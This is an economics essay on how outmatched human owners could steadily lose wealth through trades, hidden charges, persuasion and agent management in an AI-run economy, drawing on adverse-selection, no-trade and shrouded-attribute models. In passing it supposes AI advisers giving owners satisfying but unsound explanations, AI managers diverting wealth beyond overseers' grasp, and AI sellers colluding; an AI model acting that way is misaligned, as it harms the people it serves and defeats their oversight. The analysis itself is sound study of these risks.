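# How owners can lose wealth to smarter counterparties and agents while their property rights hold

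## Secure ownership and the slow loss of wealth

Property law protects owners from theft, but it also leaves them free to sell, lend, invest and give away what they own, on bad terms as well as good ones. A person can therefore hold secure title and still end up poor. Suppose someone inherits a house and a portfolio of shares. They sell the house without knowing that a railway station is coming to the street, to a developer who does know. They put the proceeds into a fund whose charges they never work out, sell some of the shares to lend money to a charming acquaintance, and hand the rest to a manager who steers it towards friends' businesses. Thirty years later most of the money is gone, though nobody has robbed the owner. The owner signed every document, and a court would probably enforce most of them as written.

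Losses of this kind could matter much more if AI systems come to do nearly all paid work, and do it much better than people can. Humans would then have little to live on except their property and whatever governments chose to pay them. Several writers argue that property would be enough, provided the AIs respect it. If they do, and courts keep enforcing titles and contracts, how much could human owners still lose through ordinary dealings with far more capable parties?

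### The human species in retirement

The economist Robin Hanson has made the best-known case for optimism. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and lives on savings, so they mostly need the locals to obey the law, whereas a working emigrant wants a place that values their skills. Hanson concluded that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing a mutually acceptable law with them. If robots keep the peace with humans under the law they use among themselves, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable, though not central, place in their world.

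Hanson (2016) argues in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that once robots do almost every job, human income has to come from assets such as stock, patents and real estate. The economy might double every month instead of every fifteen years, and asset values should double about as fast. People without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. Hanson also describes a version in which the robots are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. The ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, while humans control most of the rest of the Earth and live off their investments in the em economy. He expected AI not based on brain emulation to take two to four centuries to match people in a typical field. That now looks far too long, but the argument does not depend on the date.

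He is hopeful because workers today rarely kill retirees and take their things, and he thinks kindness is only part of the reason. After a talk to about 70 retired people, he wrote in *Retiring Humans* that they readily accepted the analogy, but that many still attributed their own safety to empathy alone and overlooked the economic reasons for respecting property. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related comparison with taxpayers. An American with a six-figure income gives about a fifth of it to old people because obeying the tax law is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating, not out of any special devotion to them.

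A retiree needs savings that remain legally theirs and continue to provide income. Hanson argues for the first condition. For the second, he relies on asset values growing about as fast as the economy. Even if assets in general grow that fast, a particular retiree may no longer hold them after fifty years of buying and selling. Retirees do lose savings to relatives, salespeople and swindlers, even when nobody disputes their title.

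### Seizure and drain

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, gives a more detailed defence of secure property in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. Assadi proposes that AIs should own property too, so that they have a stake in the system. If a coalition of AIs then seized everything humans owned, each member would have to wonder whether it might be next, and overall investment would suffer. Assadi compares this to Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution and take it. They refrain mainly because doing so would wreck trust in property everywhere. Likewise, Amazon leaves the man selling ice cream on the beach alone, although its legal and organisational systems are far more sophisticated than his.

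These arguments concern what Assadi calls "violent expropriation", and related work addresses much the same threat. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that contract and property rights for AIs could lead humans and AIs out of a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by disabling or destroying the other. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) works out when a superintelligence would rather trade with humans than steal from them. However, the deterrent in Assadi's argument does not obviously prevent bad bargains. Seizure alarms other owners because it shows that property rights can fail. When a human sells an AI a mine for a tenth of its worth, those rights have worked as intended, and the buyer now relies on them. Other AIs learn only that the seller negotiated badly. Competition between buyers, concern for reputation or the law of unfair bargains might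 still protect the seller, but each of these possibilities needs its own evidence.

Here, *expropriation* means taking property against the owner's will, by force or by changing the law. *Drain* means the loss of wealth through transactions and management that are formally valid or that go unchallenged. Drain includes illegal acts such as a manager stealing from an account that nobody checks, because the owner's loss is like a loss to excessive fees in that a remedy exists and nobody uses it.

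Some cases fall between voluntary sale and expropriation. Assadi recounts Thomas Jefferson's plan to get Native American tribes to adopt intensive farming, so that they would need far less land and the United States could acquire the rest. In a 2026 podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan asked whether the tribes would have sold willingly, and Assadi described a "semi-coerced sale", in which pressure backed the offer of ploughs and training. The transfer would be recorded as a sale, even though the pressure makes it partly expropriation.

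### Who is on the other side

An *outmatched owner* is a person who holds valid title to wealth but knows much less, or reasons much less well, than the people or AIs they deal with. A *counterparty* is the other side of a trade or contract and openly acts for itself. An *agent*, human or AI, acts on the owner's behalf, for example as an adviser, trustee or asset manager. The natural response to a more capable counterparty is to hire a capable agent, and much of the disagreement about AI and wealth is about how well this protects the owner.

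Some arguments assume that delegating investment to AI advisers works. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out an argument in which everybody has about equally good AI investment advisers and therefore earns the same rate of return, so that even the least intelligent owners don't fall behind through bad investment. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published by Trammell and Patel in December 2025, likewise supposes at one step that the best AI advisers make all investment decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied the following month in *Dos Capital*, which lists the unstated premises that such a future needs. One is that humans go on making essentially rational investment decisions "in a world in which their minds are overmatched".

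That premise may not hold even when the agents are human. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that shareholders have little control over the companies they own. Managers know the business from the inside and have good reason to focus on it, while an investor with stakes in hundreds of firms has little reason to study any one of them. Beren expects the problem to get much worse when AIs run companies, because the AIs will probably be smarter and faster than the people overseeing them, and better at coordinating with each other. This also makes the ice cream seller's example less reassuring. Assadi told Filan that the man could study Amazon's corporate structures for ten years and perhaps still not understand them. That does him no harm while he sells ice cream, but if his whole income came from Amazon shares, he would have to trust someone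 else's account of what the company was doing with his money.

### What the owner lacks, and how the money leaves

An owner can be outmatched in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The simplest is knowing less than the other party. The house seller did not know about the station, and Beren notes that landowners in the Industrial Revolution could not tell, as an industrialist could, how productive a factory would be on a given site. Research or a duty of disclosure can sometimes close this gap. Worse reasoning is harder to remedy. An owner may have every term of a contract and still be unable to work out what it will cost in likely circumstances, and further disclosure gives them more to misread.

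Owners can also lose wealth because they do not realise that they are out of their depth. They therefore do not protect themselves by refusing the deal, keeping their money in something simple, or asking for a second opinion. They also do not complain afterwards, so their losses go unchallenged. A very capable AI might make this failure more common, since it could give owners an explanation that satisfies them whether or not the deal is sound.

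The money itself can leave through four channels:

- **Trades.** The owner sells too cheaply or buys too dearly, usually from a counterparty who knows what the thing is worth.
- **Products.** The owner buys a loan, a policy or an investment that goes on costing them after the sale, through charges or conditions that they did not understand.
- **Persuasion.** Somebody changes what the owner believes or wants, and the owner then gives, lends or signs away property quite willingly.
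- **Management.** An agent wastes or diverts the wealth in its care, without the owner having to decide anything at all.

Owners often lose wealth through several of these channels at once. For example, an adviser may persuade a client to buy a product that pays the adviser a commission, and the product may invest in a fund that has its own manager. Beren similarly describes the ordinary pension fund as a long chain of ownership in which middlemen take something at every link.

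### The arithmetic of a leak

Small losses matter because they compound. Let the *leak rate*, L, be the fraction of an owner's wealth lost to drain each year. A fee that buys a service worth the fee does not count towards it; an overcharge does. If the owner starts with wealth W0, earns a return r each year, and then loses the fraction L of the total, wealth after t years is

W0 × ((1 + r)(1 − L))^t

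The table applies this over 50 years at an annual return of 5%. Its last column divides the result by the growth of the whole economy, assuming the economy also grows 5% a year.

| Leak rate | Wealth after 50 years, as a multiple of the start | Share of the economy, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.5 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 0.61 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 7% | 0.30 | 0.03 |

An owner who leaks 3% a year ends up two and a half times richer and may feel well served, despite having less than a quarter of what they could have had. They grow poorer in absolute terms only when (1 + r)(1 − L) falls below 1, that is, when L exceeds r/(1 + r), or about 4.8% here. Real losses are irregular, but losing half of everything once in twenty years reduces wealth as much as a steady leak of about 3.4% a year.

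The formula leaves out spending, which retirees can't avoid. At a 5% return, someone who spends 4% of their wealth each year can lose only about 0.8% a year to drain before their capital starts to shrink. The people in Hanson's picture have no wages and live entirely on returns, so their margin is much thinner than the table suggests unless returns are much higher than 5%.

Very fast growth could protect owners from absolute loss, as long as the rate at which they lost wealth to others did not speed up too. With a return of 100% a year, owners could lose half their wealth at the end of each year and still break even. In an economy that doubled every month, they could lose more than 99.9%. But Beren thinks that turnover speeds up with growth, because new fortunes displace old ones faster. If owners lost 1% of their wealth at every monthly doubling, then after fifty years they would be vastly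 richer but hold only about a quarter of one percent of their original share of total wealth.

If the owner spends nothing, that share shrinks whenever L is greater than (r − g)/(1 + r), where r is the return and g is the economy's growth rate. Hanson observes that returns on investment have exceeded economic growth through most of history. With r at 5% and g at 3%, for example, owners could lose 1.9% a year to the leak and still keep their share. In Hanson's robot economy, assets only keep pace with growth, so any leak reduces the owner's share.

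However, a falling share of wealth is poor evidence of drain, because shares can fall without it. Assadi expects AIs to end up controlling most property almost regardless of what humans do, because AIs will earn higher wages and invest them. Unequal returns also shift shares. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. They add that when a firm's value lies in secret technology, large private investors can judge what it is worth but small investors cannot. An owner who earns 4% a year while everyone else earns 5%, without anyone taking advantage of them, loses share as fast as an owner who earns 5% but loses nearly 1% of their wealth each year to smarter counterparties and agents.

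Owners with a smaller share of total wealth have less influence over companies and governments, and find it harder to buy whatever stays scarce, such as land in a particular place. They may still live comfortably. Beren thinks that almost all humans might live in extraordinary abundance while their part of the economy shrinks towards nothing. Absolute loss threatens that comfort, and owners who can no longer sell their labour have no wages from which to rebuild.

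## Trading against people who know more

When one party to a trade knows more than the other, it tends to accept only the deals that are bad for the other side. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it is the central idea in their work on such trades, which goes back more than fifty years. Because of it, an owner can lose money on offers that look sensible, and refusing to trade is often the safest response.

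The standard account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Owners learn from driving a used car whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The cars left for sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. In one of Akerlof's examples, this continues until nobody trades at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner.

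Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why people over 65 had such difficulty buying medical insurance. The insurer was much more sophisticated than the applicants, but they could judge their own health better, so each rise in the premium drove away the healthier ones. A human owner may likewise know some things that a far more capable AI does not, but probably not what a mine or a company will be worth next year.

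### An offer that loses money at every price

In 1985 William Samuelson and Max Bazerman turned a version of Akerlof's argument into a puzzle, which *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) reprints in full. A company is drilling for oil. Depending on the result, its shares are worth between $0 and $100 to the present owners, with every value equally likely. They are worth 50% more to the buyer, who would run the company better. The buyer has to name a price before the result is in, but the seller will know the result before answering. How much should the buyer offer?

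Most people reason that the shares are worth $50 on average to the seller and therefore $75 to the buyer, so that an offer of $60 should leave both better off. But the seller accepts a price p only when v is no higher than p. If the seller accepts, v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to p, and averages p/2. The shares are then worth, on average,

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer who has just paid p for them. At $60, the seller accepts 60% of the time, and the buyer gets shares worth $45 on average. A lower offer loses less money but the same quarter of the price. Above $100 the seller always accepts, and the buyer gets $75 worth of shares on average. The best offer is therefore nothing, although the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller. The buyer would break even only if it were worth twice as much to them.

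The loss is also easy to miss because the buyer profits on a third of completed purchases, those in which v is above two-thirds of the price. Someone who bought a few companies this way could conclude that the method worked.

Thaler reports that more than 90% of the subjects in the original experiment made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75, whether or not they were playing for money. In a later study, 69 MBA students made twenty attempts each and were told after each one what the company had been worth and how much they had made or lost. Five learned to offer a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and their average offer rose slightly towards the end.

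In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009), Charness and Levin investigated why buyers overbid. They replaced the company with a hundred face-down cards on a computer screen and removed the seller, so nobody had to guess what another person was thinking. People still bid too much. Overbidding was less common, but still substantial, when there were only two possible values. When Charness and Levin rewrote the choice as a set of plain lotteries, about 80% of people chose correctly. They concluded that people find it hard to work out what they could infer from a future event, such as the acceptance of their bid. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and also discusses an experiment in which the same mistake makes buyers too cautious. In one version, the best bid was 1.00 and a buyer who ignored adverse selection would bid 0.81, but actual bids were even lower.

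The lottery result suggests that a good adviser could prevent much of the damage just by restating the problem. Experience is less dependable. Thaler describes an auction experiment in which construction managers who bid for contracts professionally did no better than students. The experimenters believed that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade that did not work in the laboratory. Human owners' rules of thumb might likewise fail in an economy that AIs had rebuilt.

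AI advisers can make the mistake too. When several people bid for something worth the same to all of them, and each has only a rough estimate of its value, the winner is often the one who overestimated most. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested language models in such auctions where the winner pays their own bid. The winning models lost money on average, and lost more as the number of bidders rose from four to seven. Models have improved greatly since July 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a reason to test an adviser on such problems before relying on it.

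People who live off their property will often be selling, and sellers face a similar trap. Suppose that a mine is worth somewhere between 0 and 100 to an AI company, with every value equally likely, and two-thirds as much to the human who owns it. Only the company knows the exact value. The owner estimates that keeping the mine is worth about 33 on average, and asks for 40. The company buys only if the mine is worth at least 40 to it. When it does buy, the mine is worth 70 to the company on average and about 47 to the owner, so the owner loses about 7 on an average sale.

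A higher price would help. At 75, the company would buy only a quarter of the time, but when it did, the owner would receive about 17 more than the mine was worth to them. To choose that price, however, the owner needs some idea of the most the mine could be worth to the company, and an AI may have found a use for it that no human has thought of.

A contract that ties payment to what the asset proves to be worth can avoid the guesswork. The buyer in the oil puzzle could promise to pay 1.25v once the drilling result was public, which would leave each side better off by a quarter of v. The mine's owner could take a royalty on output instead of a lump sum, provided they could check how much the mine produced. An expert middleman could also vouch for quality, but Akerlof points out that merchants who can identify and guarantee good cars may earn as much as the whole difference between what the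 buyer would pay and what the seller would accept.

### Refusing to bet

In the oil puzzle, both sides could gain from a sale if they had the same information. Many financial trades offer no such gain. If one person sells a share because they expect it to fall, and another buys it because they expect it to rise, they are betting against each other. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that, under certain conditions, rational people would refuse such bets.

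Their theorem is closely related to an earlier result. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows that if two people start with the same beliefs and then see different evidence, their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. Each person's estimate gives the other person evidence, so they cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Yet two people who bet against each other seem to disagree knowingly, since each can see that the other has accepted the bet.

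Milgrom and Stokey make four assumptions:

- Before anyone receives private information, no trade could make one person better off without making another worse off. Nobody needs to trade for cash or insurance.
- The traders are risk-averse, or at least do not enjoy risk.
- They agree on how to interpret evidence. In symbols, if x is the evidence and θ is whatever determines the payoffs, the probability of x given θ is the same for every trader. They may still start with different views about θ.
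- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to accept it.

If private information then arrives, none of them expects to gain from any trade they agree on. If they all strictly dislike risk, they do not trade at all.

An example from the paper shows why. Two people, here called Ann and Ben, are considering a one-dollar bet. The table gives the chances out of 100 that each of five possible situations arises and that Ann or Ben wins.

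| Situation | Ann wins | Ben wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

Ann can tell only whether the situation is in the group {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Ben can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose it is situation 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, where she wins 20 times out of 30. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, where he also wins 20 times out of 30. If they think no further, both accept, and each expects to win two times in three.

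Now suppose each also considers when the other would refuse. In situation 1, Ben knows he would probably lose, so he turns the bet down. If Ann sees {1, 2} and Ben accepts, it must be situation 2, where she usually loses. So she should refuse whenever she sees {1, 2}. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse whenever he sees {4, 5}. When Ann sees {3, 4}, she can work out that Ben will accept only in situation 3, where the odds are even, so she declines if she dislikes risk even slightly.

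An outmatched owner need only ask why someone much better informed wants to trade with them, and refuse if the deal makes sense only as a bet. They don't have to follow the reasoning behind this rule in detail or discover what the other side knows. This defence does not weaken as the counterparty gets smarter, and if anything the case for refusing becomes more obvious.

People who lose money by speculating must therefore be departing from the theorem's assumptions. They may be overconfident in their judgement, or unaware that the other side knows more. Other owners lose because they need to trade, for instance to raise cash. A capable counterparty might also disguise a bet as something the owner needs, such as insurance or a quick sale. Refusing to trade has a downside too, since the buyer who sensibly offers nothing in the oil puzzle gives up a deal that would have created $25 of value on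 average.

### The cost of having to trade

A 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom shows what happens to people who have to trade anyway. A dealer quotes an *ask*, the price at which anyone can buy a share, and a *bid*, the price at which anyone can sell one. Suppose the share is worth either 90 or 110, with equal odds. A fraction m of traders know which. The others are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons of their own. The dealer can't tell the two groups apart, and competition with other dealers leaves the dealer no profit.

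If the share is worth 110, all the informed traders buy and so do half of the others. Buyers then make up m + (1 − m)/2 of all traders, which is (1 + m)/2. If the share is worth 90, only (1 − m)/2 of traders buy. A purchase therefore raises the probability of the higher value from one half to (1 + m)/2, and to break even the dealer has to charge

ask = 110 × (1 + m)/2 + 90 × (1 − m)/2 = 100 + 10m

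By the same reasoning the bid is 100 − 10m.

| Informed traders | Ask | Bid | Average loss to an uninformed trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 99 | 1 |
| 50% | 105 | 95 | 5 |
| 90% | 109 | 91 | 9 |

A dealer loses money to informed traders and recovers it from everyone else. An owner can therefore lose money to someone much better informed without dealing with them directly, even if the dealer is honest.

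As m nears 1, the ask approaches 110 and the bid approaches 90. Uninformed owners then buy at nearly the most the share could be worth and sell at nearly the least. Most of them would stop trading well before that point. Suppose that half of all traders are informed, and that half of the uninformed would rather stop trading than lose an average of 5 per trade. Once they leave, two-thirds of the remaining traders are informed, the average loss rises to 6.7, and more people leave. The market can unravel much as Akerlof's market for cars does.

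Some retirees can't leave the market, because they need to sell assets to pay for food and housing. If they sell 4% of their wealth each year at 10% below its value, they lose about 0.4% of their wealth a year. At a 5% return, that is half of what they can lose each year before their capital starts to shrink. The discount depends on how much the informed traders know. It should usually be far smaller than 10% for shares in a large, widely followed company, but it could be larger for a private business or a piece of land.

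### Losses in Taiwan and India

*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the full trading history of every investor in Taiwan. It found that trading reduced the returns of individuals as a group by 3.8 percentage points a year. Their losses were equivalent to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product, or 2.8% of all personal income. Institutions' returns rose by 1.5 percentage points a year from trading.

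Nearly all of the individuals' trading losses came from "aggressive" orders, in which a trader accepts a price already on offer instead of waiting for someone to accept theirs. Glosten and Milgrom's uninformed traders do the same when they buy at the ask and sell at the bid. The 3.8 points also include commissions and transaction taxes, so better-informed traders collected only part of the money. The owner still loses the full amount, which would turn a 5% return into 1.2%. Over fifty years, wealth would then grow 1.8-fold instead of 11.5-fold.

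India's market regulator, SEBI, has studied a much more speculative kind of trading, in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or an index. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) combines exchange records for the whole market with client records from fifteen brokers, who serve about 90% of individual traders. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of individuals in the broker sample lost money after costs. Together they lost ₹917 billion, or about ₹117,000 per trader. Most of the losses came from options, often ones traded within a day or so of expiry.

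Before costs, one trader's loss on derivatives is roughly another's profit. According to the exchange records, individuals lost ₹722 billion before costs, while firms trading with their own money made ₹445 billion and foreign investors made ₹139 billion. Ten of the trading firms earned about three-quarters of their group's profit.

Patankar and Rath report that "algo entities" made 99% of the profits of the trading firms and foreign investors. The study counts a firm as an algo entity if it placed even one algorithmic order during the year, so the 99% can include a good deal of profit from other trading. Outlook Business' *Nearly 90% Retail F&O Traders Lost Money in FY26* presents the figure as evidence of a technological advantage, which may well be real, but the figure doesn't separate algorithmic profits from the rest. Individuals in the same category lost ₹517 billion over two years,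 though some of them had not chosen to use an algorithm. Their brokers had closed their positions automatically.

Some of the trading firms' profit also pays for a service, since they are the market's main dealers and make it easier for others to buy and sell. The study is descriptive and does not separate losses to better-informed traders from losses due to bad luck or a taste for gambling. At the end of the two-year period, 78% of the traders had less than ₹100,000 in shares and share funds. This group bore 70% of the losses over those two years, an average of roughly ₹150,000 each, which is more than any of them had left in shares.

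Outlook Business suggests that losses alone may not keep people from coming back. Still, about 4.6 million people who traded in the year to March 2025 did not trade in the following year. Persistence doesn't seem to help those who stay. Patankar and Rath cite a Brazilian study of people who took up day trading in index futures, which found that 97% of those who kept going for more than 300 days lost money.

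Most of the Indian traders could have avoided these losses by not trading, as the no-trade theorem implies they should have. The professionals' advantages in information, speed and discipline were enough to cause these losses, yet they are small compared with those AIs may come to have over humans. It would therefore be unwise to assume that owners will reliably recognise when not to trade.

### Buying the whole market

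In UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, Barber advises investors to buy and hold diversified investments, such as low-cost mutual funds, and to avoid frequent trading. The simplest version is an *index fund*, which holds the shares in a market index, usually in proportion to each company's total value, without trying to pick winners. Holding one is probably the best defence available to an outmatched owner, and it works regardless of the owner's intelligence.

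If the fund holds the same fraction of every company, all the other investors together hold the rest of the market in the same proportions, so before costs they earn the same average return as the fund. Brilliant traders can beat that average only at the expense of other traders, and the fund's owner mostly isn't one of them. The owner also benefits from other people's research. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, each trader can learn from changes in market prices everything useful in their own private information. If AIs make prices more accurate, an index investor can buy at those prices without understanding how the AIs arrived at them.

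A broad fund also reduces the cost of selling. A trader may know a secret about one company, but secrets about hundreds of companies tend to cancel out, and few people know much about the whole market that others don't. A retiree who sells a little of a broad fund each month should therefore face a much smaller discount than one who sells shares in a single firm. Hidden charges can still make a simple fund expensive.

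However, much of what people own is not in any index. Houses, farmland, family businesses and mineral rights have no constantly updated public price, and an owner may sell such an asset only once in their life. An index fund would not have helped the house seller who did not know about the railway station. Before such owners can invest in a fund, they have to sell what they have, quite possibly to a buyer who knows far more about its value. An index can also miss new sectors, so an owner may hold all of today's market and still have no stake in whatever replaces it.

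Index funds also have to trade sometimes, because companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and enter and leave the index. Insiders can choose to sell shares when they know the price is too high, and a fund that follows the index may have to buy. Charness and Levin mention a 1986 model by Kevin Rock, in which uninformed investors face a winner's curse when companies first sell shares to the public, so new shares sell at a discount. A fund that buys later, after the price has risen, doesn't get the discount. These costs are probably small today, but they could grow if insiders came to know much more than other investors.

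A fund also doesn't protect its owner when they spend the money. Retirees still buy insurance, medical care and repairs from sellers who know more about these things than they do, and they can't refuse all of these trades. If a retiree spends 4% of their wealth each year and pays a tenth too much for everything, they lose about 0.4% of their wealth a year. They would lose about the same amount by selling the assets that fund their spending for a tenth less than they are worth.

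The owner also has to leave the fund alone for decades, while other people keep suggesting what they say are better uses for the money. Even after thirty years of leaving it alone, an owner can lose half of it by investing in one worthless venture.

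## Complex financial products and hidden charges

An owner who refuses every bet still has to buy insurance, borrow money and put savings somewhere, usually through firms that understand these products much better than the owner does. Economists sometimes say owners don't need to know what a product is worth, because competition among sellers keeps prices close to costs.

In his lecture notes *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), the economist David Laibson describes someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everybody at the same ordinary price. But if they believe that only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them a fortune.

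Apples also have a single price that everyone can see. Many financial products carry charges that buyers notice only after buying, and competition protects them less well against these charges.

### Who pays a hidden charge

The best-known model of hidden charges comes from Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). Sellers compete on the price of a basic product, such as a hotel room, a printer or a bank account, and add charges for things like parking, ink or a low balance. Naive buyers compare only the list prices, while careful buyers expect the added charges and can avoid them with some effort. Sellers could advertise these charges at no cost, but they may prefer to hide them.

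Suppose a product costs 100 to supply. Half the buyers are naive and pay a hidden charge of 30, which is pure profit for the seller. The other half avoid the charge by spending time and effort worth 5 to them. The charge brings in an average of 15 per customer, and competition forces sellers to pass this on by cutting the list price to 85. Naive buyers therefore pay 115 in total, while careful buyers pay 85 plus effort worth 5, for a total burden of 90.

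The sellers end up with no extra profit. They take 15 too much from each naive buyer and pass it on to a careful one, who wastes 5 of it on avoiding the charge. In general, if c is the cost of supply, h the hidden charge, e the effort of avoiding it and α the naive share of buyers, then

list price = c − αh

naive buyer pays c + (1 − α)h

careful buyer bears c − αh + e

If every buyer is naive, competition lowers the list price to 70, which offsets the whole hidden charge of 30, and everyone pays 100 in total. The same thing happens if even careful buyers can't avoid the charge. Naive buyers lose money only when they share a market with buyers who know how to avoid the charge, and they lose more as the number of those buyers grows.

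| Naive share of buyers | List price | Naive buyer pays | Careful buyer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 100 | n/a |
| 50% | 85 | 115 | 90 |
| 20% | 94 | 124 | 99 |
| 10% | 95 | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, sellers no longer hide the charge. A hidden charge of 30 paid by a tenth of customers brings in an average of only 3 per customer. A charge of 5 is low enough that careful buyers will pay it too, so it brings in 5 per customer. Hiding the charge is more profitable only when the naive share is above e/h, which is one-sixth here.

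If humans and AIs buy from the same sellers, the humans could easily be the naive 20%, while the AIs get the discount. AI assistants that read contracts for people would help their users but could make things worse for everyone else. Suppose an assistant cut the cost of avoiding the charge from 5 to 0.5. Sellers would then gain from hiding the charge even if only one buyer in sixty were naive. If 2% of buyers still had no assistant, or had a bad one, each of them would pay 129.40.

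### Why honest rivals do not expose the charge

An honest competitor may not end this arrangement, because warning buyers about the hidden charge may not win it any customers. Suppose a firm offers the product for 100 with no extras and warns the public about the charge of 30 elsewhere. Buyers who hear the warning can pay the honest firm 100, or stay with their current seller, avoid the charge, and bear a total of 90. They stay, so the campaign helps them and hurts the other sellers but brings the honest firm no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

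If a fund company explains that picking stocks rarely works and that fees matter more, its customers will move to index funds, which earn the company very little. Few firms therefore have much reason to give outmatched investors the advice that would help them most.

Many buyers seem naive about charges. In a British survey that Gabaix and Laibson cite, half the respondents knew nothing about what their own bank charged for common services. Only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Laibson found a Hewlett-Packard printer on sale for $29.99 and calculated that the ink for 500 pages a month would cost $2,400 over four years.

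Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers learn to avoid extra fees, paying less the longer they have had their accounts. But they still expect hidden charges to survive, because new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new charges. A customer has many chances to notice a monthly bank fee but may buy only one annuity in their life. AI sellers might also devise new charges faster than people could learn to avoid the old ones.

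### Why a crowd of sellers may not help

Buyers can also misjudge the product itself. Laibson describes a model in which many sellers offer the same product, but each buyer misjudges its value by a different random amount for each seller and chooses the offer that looks best. Buyers tend to pick the seller whose product they overrate most, much as the bidder who overestimates most tends to win an auction. Each seller can charge more than its costs because some buyers will always overrate its version.

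Adding sellers reduces this markup slowly if the errors follow a bell curve. With a hundred sellers it is still 61% of what it was with ten, and with a million it is 32%. If the errors are instead spread evenly between two limits, the markup with a hundred sellers is only a tenth of what it was with ten. In both cases the markup is proportional to the size of the typical error, so sellers as a group profit from whatever keeps buyers confused.

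### Being traded out of one's savings

A cleverer trader might also strip a person of their wealth through a series of exchanges, each of which the person is happy to make. Economists call this a *money pump* or a *Dutch book*. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proved that competition prevents it under certain conditions.

In an example from Laibson's lecture notes, someone has the right to consume 3 units of goods today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day, they care twice as much about that day as about any later one. Today they would like to even out their consumption over the two later days, and they wrongly assume that they will still want this tomorrow.

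A lone trader offers them 2.91 today and 1.46 on each of the later days. They think this is at least as good as what they had, so they accept. The next day they want more right away, so they accept 1.84 that day and 0.92 the day after. They end up with less on all three days than they originally had, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit out of the original six.

When traders compete, the same person gets better terms. They exchange 2 and 1 for 1.5 and 1.5, and a day later they exchange those back for 2 and 1, so they lose nothing from the pointless trading.

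Laibson and Yariv's theorem holds even if people are completely wrong about their own future behaviour, but it requires competition at every step and trading that costs nothing. It also requires *time-separable* preferences, meaning that the satisfaction someone gets from consuming on one day does not depend on what they consume on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a condition that can replace this one. According to the paper's earlier version, Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* (2004), money pumps become plausible again when trading is costly and people misjudge what they will do later.

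Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only rules out trades that leave a person with strictly less than they started with. The person can still do badly by their own standards. Laibson considers someone who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days and trades in a competitive market until they have 3, 2 and 1. They still have six units in total, but the original plan was better from their point of view on each of the three days. An impatient owner could likewise use up a fortune while trading at fair prices.

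The theorem also concerns people who know what each trade gives them and are wrong only about themselves, whereas the naive buyer who pays 115 doesn't know the price. Competition can therefore stop sellers from pumping money out of a customer in Laibson and Yariv's sense while that customer still pays for other people's discounts.

### How sellers can keep the money

In the worked example, competition at least forces sellers to return the hidden charge to buyers as a group. Sellers have several ways to avoid returning it.

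Sellers can collude. If they all hold the list price at 100, naive buyers pay 130 and the sellers keep the difference. Beren expects AIs to coordinate with each other better than humans do, which is worrying because a market with hundreds of AI sellers might behave as though it had only one.

Sellers can also make it hard to leave. Gabaix and Laibson assume that the hidden charge has an upper limit, because customers will complain or leave if the fee is too high. Suppose lock-in raises this limit from 30 to 60. New naive customers get a lower list price of 70 and pay 130 in total. Naive customers who had already paid the old list price of 85 pay 145 in total.

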